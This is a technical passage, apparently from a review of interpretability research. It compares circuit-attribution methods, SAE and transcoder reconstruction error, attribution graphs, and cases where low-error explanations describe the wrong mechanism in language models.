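GIM provides clearer evidence that the two goals can conflict. Zhang and Wang found that GIM's error on the five most important heads was significantly larger than attribution patching's on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the error was 54.7% for GIM and 18.1% for attribution patching. GIM also found fewer of the true top heads in 17 of 18 comparisons.

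On MIB, however, GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, 0.93 for EAP and 0.27 for random scores. Its CPR was better than that of EAP and EAP-IG in every setting, but its CMD was only about as good as EAP-IG's. Edin and colleagues suggest this is because CMD uses the size of each score and ignores its sign, so GIM's advantage may come from telling helpful edges from harmful ones.

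The choice of error statistic also matters here. Over all heads of Pythia-410M, GIM's typical error was 2.6%, lower than attribution patching's 4.4%. GIM changes the estimates most for components that compensate for one another, which may include some of the most important heads.

### Learning the scores from the circuit test

If the aim is a good circuit, a researcher can optimise for that directly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn one score per component by repeating the following steps:

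1. Choose a random budget k and a pair of prompts.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Components with higher scores get higher weights.
3. Run the model with each component set to a mixture of its own value and its value on the other prompt. A weight of 1 keeps its own value, and a weight of 0 replaces it completely.
4. Use the gradient of the output metric to adjust the scores so that the mixed model favours the correct answer more strongly.

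Because the budget varies, one set of scores has to work for circuits of every size, with each circuit contained in the next larger one. The method partly ablates many components at once, which lets it detect redundancy. In the three-neuron example, the slope for A is 1.25 instead of 0 when a and b are both 0.5. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that the first training step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Later steps differ because the weights have changed.

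Matryoshka attribution came first on MIB's public leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 for edges, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The table shows how far the other methods' CPR fell below that of Matryoshka attribution on whole heads and MLP blocks, averaged over 12 combinations of model and task.

| Method | CPR below Matryoshka attribution |
|---|---|
| GIM | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 0.77 |
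| Exact patching | 0.92 |
| RelP | 1.33 |
| Attribution patching | 1.60 |
| Exact patching in the reverse direction | 1.78 |
| Random scores | 1.79 |

Exact patching did much better than attribution patching, so removing the approximation error helped a lot. The weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka attribution mainly on MLP blocks, where attribution patching also makes some of its largest errors. But integrated gradients and GIM, which aren't designed to match single-component effects, did slightly better than exact patching.

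That last difference comes from two settings, both on IOI. On the validation data, exact patching had a CPR of 0.76 with Gemma-2-2B and 0.42 with Llama-3.1-8B, while integrated gradients had 1.59 and 1.52. Over the other ten settings, exact patching averaged 1.27 and integrated gradients 1.25. Self-repair is a plausible cause, because researchers found backup heads in GPT-2 Small on IOI, but the comparison doesn't test this.

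Patching in the reverse direction can detect redundant components, but it misses components that work only in combination, because restoring one of them has no effect while the others are missing. On MIB it did no better than random scores.

RelP's result also shows that a better correlation with measured effects may not give a better circuit. On the IOI task, RelP's estimates correlated with those effects better than attribution patching's did in GPT-2, but both methods had a CPR of 0.25 in the validation runs for GPT-2 Small. A method gets that score if its circuits do nothing until they contain more than half the components. One possible reason is that the ranking put an indispensable component in the bottom half, since leaving out one such component can ruin every circuit too small to include it.

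Accurate estimates for single neurons do not guarantee the best circuit. Attribution patching is usually accurate for neurons after the nonlinearity, so integrated gradients has little error left to remove. On eight grammar and arithmetic tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching (1.49) and integrated gradients (1.47) had almost the same average CPR, while Matryoshka attribution reached 6.22.

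### What a high CPR rewards

Some of that advantage comes from how CPR is calculated. Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out that faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for poor ones at others. Large circuits also dominate the score, because circuits with 50% to 100% of the components make up half of the range. They therefore introduce compactness, which measures how often a circuit still prefers the correct answer and gives small circuits much more weight.

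For edges, Matryoshka attribution had a CPR of 6.59 on the validation data, compared with 1.61 for ten-step integrated gradients, but its compactness was lower, at 0.83 compared with about 0.94. CPR is average faithfulness, so on average the circuits favoured the correct answer more than six times as strongly as the model did, relative to the fully ablated model. Their CMD must therefore be at least 5.59, which makes them poor copies of the model even though they are good at the task. This follows from training the scores to maximise the logit difference. Training them to match the full model's output instead could give a closer copy.

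Optimising the joint effect doesn't ensure completeness either. In the three-neuron example, A is the best circuit of one neuron and A with C is the best circuit of two. A method that found the most faithful circuit of every size could therefore rank the neurons A, C, B. Its top two would be perfectly faithful but would leave out B, which alone can still supply five-sixths of the plural verb's lead.

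## How are neurons compared with learned features?

The size and accuracy of a circuit also depend on which components a researcher ranks. Neurons add no reconstruction error, but a circuit can contain hundreds of them and be hard to describe. SAE and transcoder features may be easier to name, but they leave out part of what the model computes.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found transcoder features clearly better than neurons, but Arora and colleagues found that neurons give circuits as small and as faithful as SAE features do. The two studies used different kinds of features and selected their neurons differently.

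### Reconstruction error and loss recovered

An SAE splits an activation vector x into two parts:

x = reconstruction + error

For a transcoder, x is the output of the MLP.

The usual measure of the error's size is the normalised squared error, with the top and bottom both averaged over many tokens:

‖error‖² / ‖x − average x‖²

The normalised squared error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than always guessing the average. Squaring can make a large error look small. For example, if x is (3, 4), the reconstruction is (3, 3) and the average is zero, the normalised squared error is 1/25, but the error vector is 1/5 as long as x.

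The model may also be more sensitive to some directions than to others, so researchers insert the reconstruction into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Then

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_model)

Suppose the loss is 3.0 in the original model, 3.3 with the SAE's reconstruction and 12 when a researcher sets the activation to zero. The SAE recovers 8.7/9, or 97%, of the loss. However, an increase of 0.3 means the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by about a quarter. This percentage of recovered loss also depends on the type of ablation. If the researcher uses average activations instead of zeros and the loss rises only to 6, the same SAE recovers 90%.

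A layer's complete set of neurons scores perfectly on both measures, and an error appears only once a researcher starts leaving some out.

Good scores don't show that the features reflect anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on normal Pythia models with SAEs trained on models with random weights. In many settings, the two kinds had similar reconstruction scores and similar automated interpretability scores, which measure how well another language model can describe what a feature responds to. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines SAEBench, a standard set of SAE quality tests, and concludes that even its most reliable metric is poor at distinguishing variants of the same SAE architecture.

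### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, and its error was 21.7%. If these are squared errors, like those in the training loss, the error vectors are roughly 34% and 47% as long as the MLP outputs.

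When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. The test is hard because Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the model was more than 80% confident. Errors in early layers also change the input to later ones.

To study a single prompt, they build a more accurate version called the local replacement model:

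1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its normalisation steps and its MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features.
3. At every layer and token, subtract the reconstruction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant. These constants are the error nodes.
4. Keep the attention patterns and scaling factors at their stored values.

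The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Its features affect one another linearly, because the remaining steps between them only add vectors and multiply them by fixed numbers. For example, a "plural subject" feature might have a total input of 2.0, with 1.5 from the token "parents", 0.3 from an earlier feature and 0.2 from an error node. The contributions add up exactly to the total, so there is no Taylor error as there is in attribution patching. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as the edges of an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens and error nodes through the features to the output.

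The linearity applies only to direct contributions to a feature's input. The feature switches off when its input falls below a threshold, so effects that pass through several features can still be nonlinear.

The error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses, so matching the output on one prompt is no evidence that the transcoder is good. Even a transcoder with no features would match the output exactly, with every MLP appearing in the graph as an error node.

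The match can also fail when a researcher changes something in the model. Suppose an MLP adds 1.0 to M, the plural verb's lead, on "The parents" and nothing on "The parent". The transcoder adds 0.6 on the first prompt and nothing on the second, so the error node for "The parents" is 0.4. If the researcher removes the plural information from an earlier layer, the real MLP's contribution drops from 1.0 to 0. In the local replacement model, the contribution drops only to 0.4, because the error node is a constant. The measured effect is −1.0, but the replacement model predicts −0.6, even though the attributions are exact for the replacement model.

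### Scoring the graph

An error node has no inputs, so a researcher who traces an output back to one can't go any further. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how often this happens. For both, they first ignore the signs of each node's inputs and convert the inputs into shares that add up to 1.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a "plural subject" feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 75% of its input from the token "parents" and 25% from another error node.

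- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. Here it is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.
- The completeness score is the average share of a node's inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. Here it is between 0.75 and 0.8. Unlike circuit completeness, it is best when it is high.

The model continues the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". In a graph for this prompt, the completeness score was 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The replacement scores were much further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37.

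Path length is a likely reason. On a different prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Losing 20% of the influence to error nodes at each of 2.3 steps leaves about 60%, and losing 22% at each of 3.7 steps leaves about 40%. This check is rough because it combines figures from two prompts, but it shows how small losses at each step can leave most of the influence unexplained.

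Pruning the graph to a readable size with the default settings removes about nine in ten nodes and 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. In one example, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55, when removed nodes were counted as errors.

Unusual text can produce a graph with few interpretable nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with misspellings and random capital letters, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

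### Perturbing the replacement and the original

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs against the original model by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recording how the later features changed. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which features most affect one another, but rank correlation doesn't test whether the predicted effects are the right size.

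In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared how the activations shifted in later layers. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the lengths of the two shifts. So the shift in the replacement model was roughly the right size at that layer, and most of the error was in its direction.

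The errors grew with each layer, and the size of the shift could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the fixed scaling factors are responsible. In the original model, normalisation would adjust to a larger vector and limit its effect, but the local replacement model can't do this.

The largest transcoders had the lowest reconstruction error but did slightly worse than smaller ones in this test. A researcher who chose between transcoders by reconstruction error alone could therefore pick the one that predicts interventions less well.

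Both tests are also lenient in one respect, because Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed in the original model too. In normal use, changing one feature could alter where later heads attend, and the graphs can't predict that.

### Transcoders and thresholded neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with neurons by setting every neuron below an activation threshold to zero and treating the rest as features, using a range of thresholds. A higher threshold leaves fewer neurons, and strongly active neurons tend to be easier to interpret, but the error grows because more of the layer is missing. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on reconstruction error, number of active units and interpretability.

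Arora and colleagues object that this baseline selects neurons by activation, not by attribution. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3.0 and adds 0.01 to M per unit, while another has an activation of 0.4 and adds 2.0 per unit. The first contributes 0.03 and the second 0.8. An activation threshold of 1.0 would keep only the first neuron, while choosing the top neuron by attribution would keep only the second. Much of the baseline's error could therefore come from removing the wrong neurons.

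Thresholding is still a fair test of whether a few neurons can stand in for a whole layer on any text, before anyone has chosen a behaviour to explain. Transcoder features have to meet the same requirement. For explaining a particular behaviour, however, the relevant comparison is with neurons that matter for that behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues didn't make that comparison, though they do expect attribution graphs made of raw neurons to yield useful insights.

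### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues used attribution to select neurons in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with four kinds of sentence. The simplest is "The parents", and the others place more words around the subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they ranked the components on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs, using average activations for the ablations.

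They repeated this for neurons, for the coordinates of the MLP output, attention output and residual stream, and for SAE features. The SAEs come from Llama Scope, a public collection, and each has eight times as many features as the vector it reconstructs has coordinates.

With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than equally effective circuits of MLP output coordinates. One reason is that each neuron writes to the residual stream in its own direction, which usually involves most of the 4,096 coordinates. If a neuron writes equally strongly to all of them, a circuit needs about 3,700 coordinates to keep 90% of that direction's squared length, but only one component to keep the neuron itself.

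Earlier researchers who represented neurons by MLP output coordinates were bound to find that SAE features give far smaller circuits, but much of that advantage came from where they read the activations.

Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features when Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients. RelP closed the remaining gap to the SAEs trained on MLP outputs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so 200 neurons is less than 0.05% of the neurons at a single token. RelP helped the SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help the SAEs on the residual stream.

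| Where neurons are read | Attribution method | Circuits compared with those of MLP SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | Integrated gradients | Far larger |
| After the nonlinearity | Integrated gradients | Somewhat larger |
| After the nonlinearity | RelP | About the same size |

The model and sentences are the same in every row, so the conclusion about neurons depends on two choices unrelated to how the model handles agreement.

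It is less clear why RelP helped. The agreement experiments compare it only with integrated gradients, not with plain attribution patching, which is already accurate for single neurons after the nonlinearity. Arora and colleagues did include attribution patching in their tests on MIB's edge circuits in Llama 3.1, where its average CMD was 0.08, the same as RelP's. Those circuits consist of whole heads and MLPs, so the result may not hold for neurons.

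The advantage of neurons over MLP outputs is better established. Arora and colleagues also found it when they scored the components without paired prompts, when they ablated with zeros, and when they tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller Gemma model, SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features gave circuits of about the same size.

Still, all these tests involve the choice between a singular and a plural verb. The neuron circuits also leave the attention heads intact, so the 200 neurons account only for what the MLPs contribute to subject-verb agreement. The features in this comparison come from SAEs, and neither study tests transcoder features against neurons selected by attribution, so the two conclusions don't strictly contradict each other.

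### Small circuits that are hard to name

Arora and colleagues also examined a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for this task. But its automatically generated description begins "words indicating qualities or categories", and the description of another important neuron, in layer 19, is about chemical production. Someone relying on these descriptions would have little idea what the circuit does.

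Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections (edges) to reach a faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping similar neurons.

Learned features don't remove this problem either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku continues with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word fits. Features also became more specific as the transcoders grew, so a larger transcoder may need more features to represent one idea, even though it has less reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand.

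Training takes additional compute. They estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours to train on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip.

### Are the errors random noise?

An SAE's errors are partly predictable from the original activations, so researchers can't dismiss them as small random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear function to predict the error vector from the activation, using 150,000 activations, and checked it on 97,000 others. The function explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, depending on the SAE. The length of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear function explaining 80% to 95% of its variance in most layers.

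The SAEs seem to miss particular directions in the activations as well as shorten them. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals. If shortening were the only problem, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, making an SAE wider while keeping the same number of active features reduced only the part of the error that the linear function could predict. The rest stayed about the same size. If this continues, larger SAEs will stop improving before the error reaches zero.

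Engels and colleagues suspect that this persistent part doesn't consist of features that a larger SAE could learn. To test this, they trained one new SAE on the predictable part of the error and another on the rest. The first left 54% of the variance unexplained and the second 59%, and the second SAE's features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small and come from the errors of a single SAE, so they are weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind. Both parts affect the model's predictions, though, because each increased the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

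There is less agreement about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that they increase the loss more than random changes of the same length. According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies found that this difference disappears when the errors are compared with changes that point from one real activation toward another. This suggests that SAE errors do about as much damage as moving one real activation the same distance toward another.

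An error node in an attribution graph may therefore contain information the task depends on, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10% of an SAE's total error from SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the model. So some of an error node's content can be traced to those earlier parts, although the graph shows the node without inputs.

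### Error nodes in the circuit count

Comparing neurons with SAE features requires a rule for handling these errors. Suppose an SAE circuit for Llama 3.1 8B has 100 features and 10 error nodes, and each error node is a vector with 4,096 coordinates. Ablating the error nodes lowers the circuit's faithfulness from 0.95 to 0.60.

| Treatment of the error nodes | Circuit size | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
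| Count each as one component | 110 | 0.95 |
| Count every coordinate | 41,060 | 0.95 |
| Leave them out and ablate them | 100 | 0.60 |

Arora and colleagues used the first rule, which comes from the benchmark's designers, Samuel Marks and colleagues. It allows an error node into the circuit, like any feature, if its attribution score is high enough. This favours SAEs, because one error node can contain everything the SAE failed to reconstruct at that point. Including error nodes can also improve the completeness score, since ablating the circuit then removes that information too. The finding that neurons match SAE features is therefore somewhat stronger than the circuit sizes suggest.

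Applying the rule to neurons shows how generous it is. A researcher could group all the neurons that a circuit leaves out into one "remainder" component per layer. At each token, 32 of these components would reproduce every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B exactly, without identifying any useful neurons.

Ablating all the error nodes is a stricter test of the features, but a low score may reflect where the researcher placed the SAEs more than how well the features describe the behaviour. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors of residual-stream SAEs did much more damage than removing those of MLP and attention SAEs. Everything that earlier layers have computed passes through the residual stream, so ablating an error there can remove information that no MLP or attention head in that layer produced.

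## Can an explanation with low error describe the wrong mechanism?

An explanation can describe the wrong mechanism even when its error is almost zero. Researchers usually measure error by comparing outputs on a chosen set of inputs. Two explanations that describe different mechanisms but predict the same outputs on those inputs have the same error, so researchers can't tell from the error which mechanism the model uses.

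Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model chooses between "is" and "are". The model might use the number of the subject or the number of the noun nearest to the verb.

| Prompt | Verb if the subject decides | Verb if the nearest noun decides |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | are |
| The parent | is | is |
| The secretaries near the cars | are | are |
| The secretary near the cars | is | are |

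Both explanations fit the first three prompts equally well and differ only on the last. A researcher who tested only pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent" would miss the difference.

An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it matches the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses the analogy of sorting, where many algorithms return the same sorted list but take different steps.

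The argument assumes that the error measures only the model's final output, which isn't always true. Activation patching changes components inside the model, and a transcoder has to match the output of the MLP it replaces, not just the model's final output. The argument also assumes that several mechanisms produce the same outputs on the chosen inputs. How often they do is an empirical question, and the clearest answers come from networks small enough to search completely.

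### Mechanisms that agree on every input

XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". The two formulas use different intermediate gates but give the right answer for all four input combinations, so checking outputs on more inputs can't show which one the network uses.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then checked every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. On average, each of these circuits had 536 ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations.

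Testing the intermediate steps also failed to identify a single mechanism. Méloux and colleagues took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could act as each formula's intermediate gates. They tested each match by replacing the neurons' activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

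These counts probably overstate the number of different mechanisms. A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit, and a formula counts again if it fits a different group of neurons. Even so, two different formulas passed the same causal test.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

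Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least as many. They acknowledge that these experiments are far from a language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

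A wrong explanation can also pass a causal test if the test uses too narrow a range of inputs. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, where only the first affects the output. An explanation that attributes the output to the second input still passes a formal test of causal abstraction, which checks that every intervention on the explanation's intermediate steps has a matching intervention in the model. The explanation fails when the two inputs differ.

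Stating the condition under which an explanation holds, in this case that the inputs are equal, makes its predictions correct but does not ensure that it describes the right mechanism. In the verb example, a researcher could claim that the nearest noun determines the verb form whenever it has the same number as the subject. This claim would never predict the wrong form, but it would name the wrong cause if the model uses the subject. Rejecting every explanation with such a condition would still be too strict, because models sometimes rely on regularities that hold only in typical text.

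### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah regards the move from SAEs to transcoders as a bigger change than he first realised. A poor set of SAE features can make a computation hard to follow, but a transcoder can reach the same result through a different computation.

A transcoder for one layer has to match that layer's real output after a single nonlinear step. This limits how far its mechanism can differ from the model's, so it can't replace the whole model with something unrelated. Olah points out that if two sorting programs had to hold the same contents in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same program. He then constructs a case in which a transcoder's mechanism differs from the model's within a single layer.

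The layer in this toy model computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. It does so exactly, with two neurons per coordinate:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Each coordinate of a training input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs finds almost exactly the same neurons as the original layer. Olah then makes 5% of the training data one repeated input, p, which is 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 in the rest. The transcoder now learns an extra feature that responds to p and outputs p:

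contribution = p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

The features that normally handle the first three coordinates also shift so that they stay inactive on p. The original layer has no counterpart to this extra feature, so the transcoder has memorised an input that the layer processes like any other.

The cause is the penalty on active features, which training uses to keep transcoders sparse. The faithful solution needs three active features for p, while the memorised one needs only one. Olah found that memorised features form when an input repeats often enough and the penalty is strong enough. How much the transcoder memorises depends on the product of the repetition rate and the penalty strength.

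This may not show up in the output error. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On p, the three coordinates add up to 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and the output is exactly right. Lowering the first coordinate to 0.9 changes the real layer's first three outputs to 0.9, 1 and 1. If only the memorised feature is active, the transcoder gives 0.9 for all three. An attribution graph built from it would show each input affecting all three outputs, although the real layer handles them separately.

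Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For the three coordinates at p, the real layer's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's table has ones everywhere. Training can penalise the sum of the squared differences, which is 6 here because six entries are wrong by 1. Full tables would take too much compute for a large layer, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by random vectors and compares the results, which gives an equivalent penalty on average.

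With this penalty, the memorised feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted. A transcoder might also lower the penalty without learning the right mechanism, by adding barely active features with large weights, which change the derivatives a lot but add little to the sparsity penalty. Matching the derivatives perfectly may not even be desirable, because real neurons often help represent several features at once, and this adds small derivatives that a good explanation should leave out.

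Olah presents this work as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it. A transcoder feature for memorised data isn't always a mistake, because language models do memorise some text and a faithful transcoder should have features for it. The toy model shows only that finding such a feature in a transcoder is weak evidence that the original model has one.

### A two-step computation in one step

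The limit on divergence is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the consequence in a toy model that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The model has two MLP layers with weights set by hand, so the true mechanism is known:

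1. Four neurons in the first layer compute the two XORs. One of them is ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 if a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. Another covers the opposite case, and two more do the same for c and d.
2. One neuron in the second layer adds up these four activations, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but under enough sparsity pressure it replaced the two-step computation with a lookup table. It used eight first-layer features and none from the second layer. Four of the eight were each active on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four handled cases in which an XOR is false.

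Separate transcoders for each layer also had no error, but the second one took its input from the XOR results, as the real neuron does. Because both replacements have zero output error on the 16 inputs, that measure can't show which one is faithful, but a researcher can find out by intervening between the layers. Deleting the XOR results before the second layer stops the real model from detecting that the expression is true, while the cross-layer transcoder predicts no change in the final answer because its features bypass that step.

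The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because activating another feature increases the penalty more than having an active feature write to another layer. The penalty that Anthropic's researchers use treats a feature's output vectors as one long vector, so a feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined strength of √4 = 2. Four separate features, each writing to one layer with strength 1, would have a total of 4. Adding up the strengths for each layer separately would remove this advantage, though in an informal trial on Qwen3 this had little effect on how evenly the layers used their features.

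Some evidence of the same bias also appears in real language models. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the positive contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whereas every layer contributed a similar amount with per-layer transcoders.

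This also casts doubt on one apparent advantage of cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that they give shorter paths from the tokens to the output, but some of those paths may be short because the transcoder skips steps that the model takes.

The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same prediction. Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence. With per-layer transcoders, the prediction came partly from features for forms of "sell" and partly from features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling". With the cross-layer transcoder, there was no counterpart to the verb features, and the prediction looked like pure memorisation.

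The suppression test supports the per-layer account because it shows the verb features affect the real model on this text. But nobody knows the true mechanism here, and a change that pushes the model towards "selling" doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that route. The two transcoders for Gemma also came from different developers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. The paper calls its evidence from language models preliminary.

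### Different circuits with the same behaviour

If many circuits reproduce a behaviour, researchers who repeat a search should find different ones. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from an earlier sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" continues with "D". They made four datasets, each with words of a different frequency, plus a mixed control set. They drew each dataset three times, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

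ACDC, the algorithm used to find the circuits, goes through the connections between components and removes each one whose ablation barely changes the model's predictions. It measures the effect of each ablation directly, so errors in gradient-based estimates can't explain any differences between the circuits.

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits found from different draws at the same word frequency. Yet each circuit did almost exactly as well on the other two draws as on its own. The differences between circuits for different word frequencies also seemed to have no special function. Makou and colleagues found that adding the connections unique to one condition to those common to all five raised the largest model's accuracy by 0.76 on that condition and by 0.73 on the others. They use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that look specialised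 but aren't.

The likely reason is redundancy. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, so other connections were needed. Connections unique to one condition could supply the rest, but so could those shared by at least three conditions, which brought accuracy to at least 99% of the full circuit's in every model except the smallest. If several connections can do the same job, ACDC needs to keep only some of them, and small differences between datasets can determine which.

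Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits share one mechanism. If so, a researcher who found any of them would have roughly the right account, which would answer part of the worry about low error. However, much of their evidence concerns outputs. They also replaced the model's internal activations for words of one frequency with those for another, and the output changed to match the replacement at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But they report this result for the layer where the swap worked best, which was layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then, the residual stream at the last position largely contains the answer, so replacing it would change the output whatever mechanism had produced that answer.

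The common connections themselves are better evidence, because they include most of the known copying mechanism, in which one set of heads marks which token came before each position and another set uses this to find the earlier sequence and copy what followed. But Makou and colleagues couldn't construct a variant of the task that the model solves by a different mechanism, so it is hard to know whether their tests would have detected a real difference.

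Makou and colleagues' results also depend on ablating individual connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. When Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all conditions, accuracy rose by between 0.22 and 0.85, with the largest increase in the largest model. Testing whole components can therefore make a very incomplete circuit look accurate.

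Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much less agreement in function. He or she searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small under thousands of combinations of published settings, such as the search method, ablation and evaluation metric, and 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04. About 48% were mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late layers, so two careful researchers could easily reach opposite conclusions about where the behaviour arises. Agreement on the circuits' function was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

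These findings may not contradict those of Makou and colleagues, because the circuits had to meet different standards. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit from Makou and colleagues recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Just over half of Mahale's circuits qualified on comprehensiveness, which tests whether removing a circuit damages the behaviour, not whether the circuit can produce it alone. A third of them contained only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. If many of these circuits reproduce the behaviour poorly, the differences between them don't show that low-error explanations differ. The circuits weren't arbitrary, though, since the main layers differed in 27% of pairs of the same size, compared with 38% for random circuits.

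### Circuits that pruning creates

A search can also find a circuit that works in a way the full model doesn't. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, hoping to make their circuits easier to understand. To find a circuit, they used an optimiser to choose which activations, or nodes, to keep for a task, and ablated the rest. A replication with small models trained on simple stories also found small circuits that were easy to interpret, but several of them didn't match the full model.

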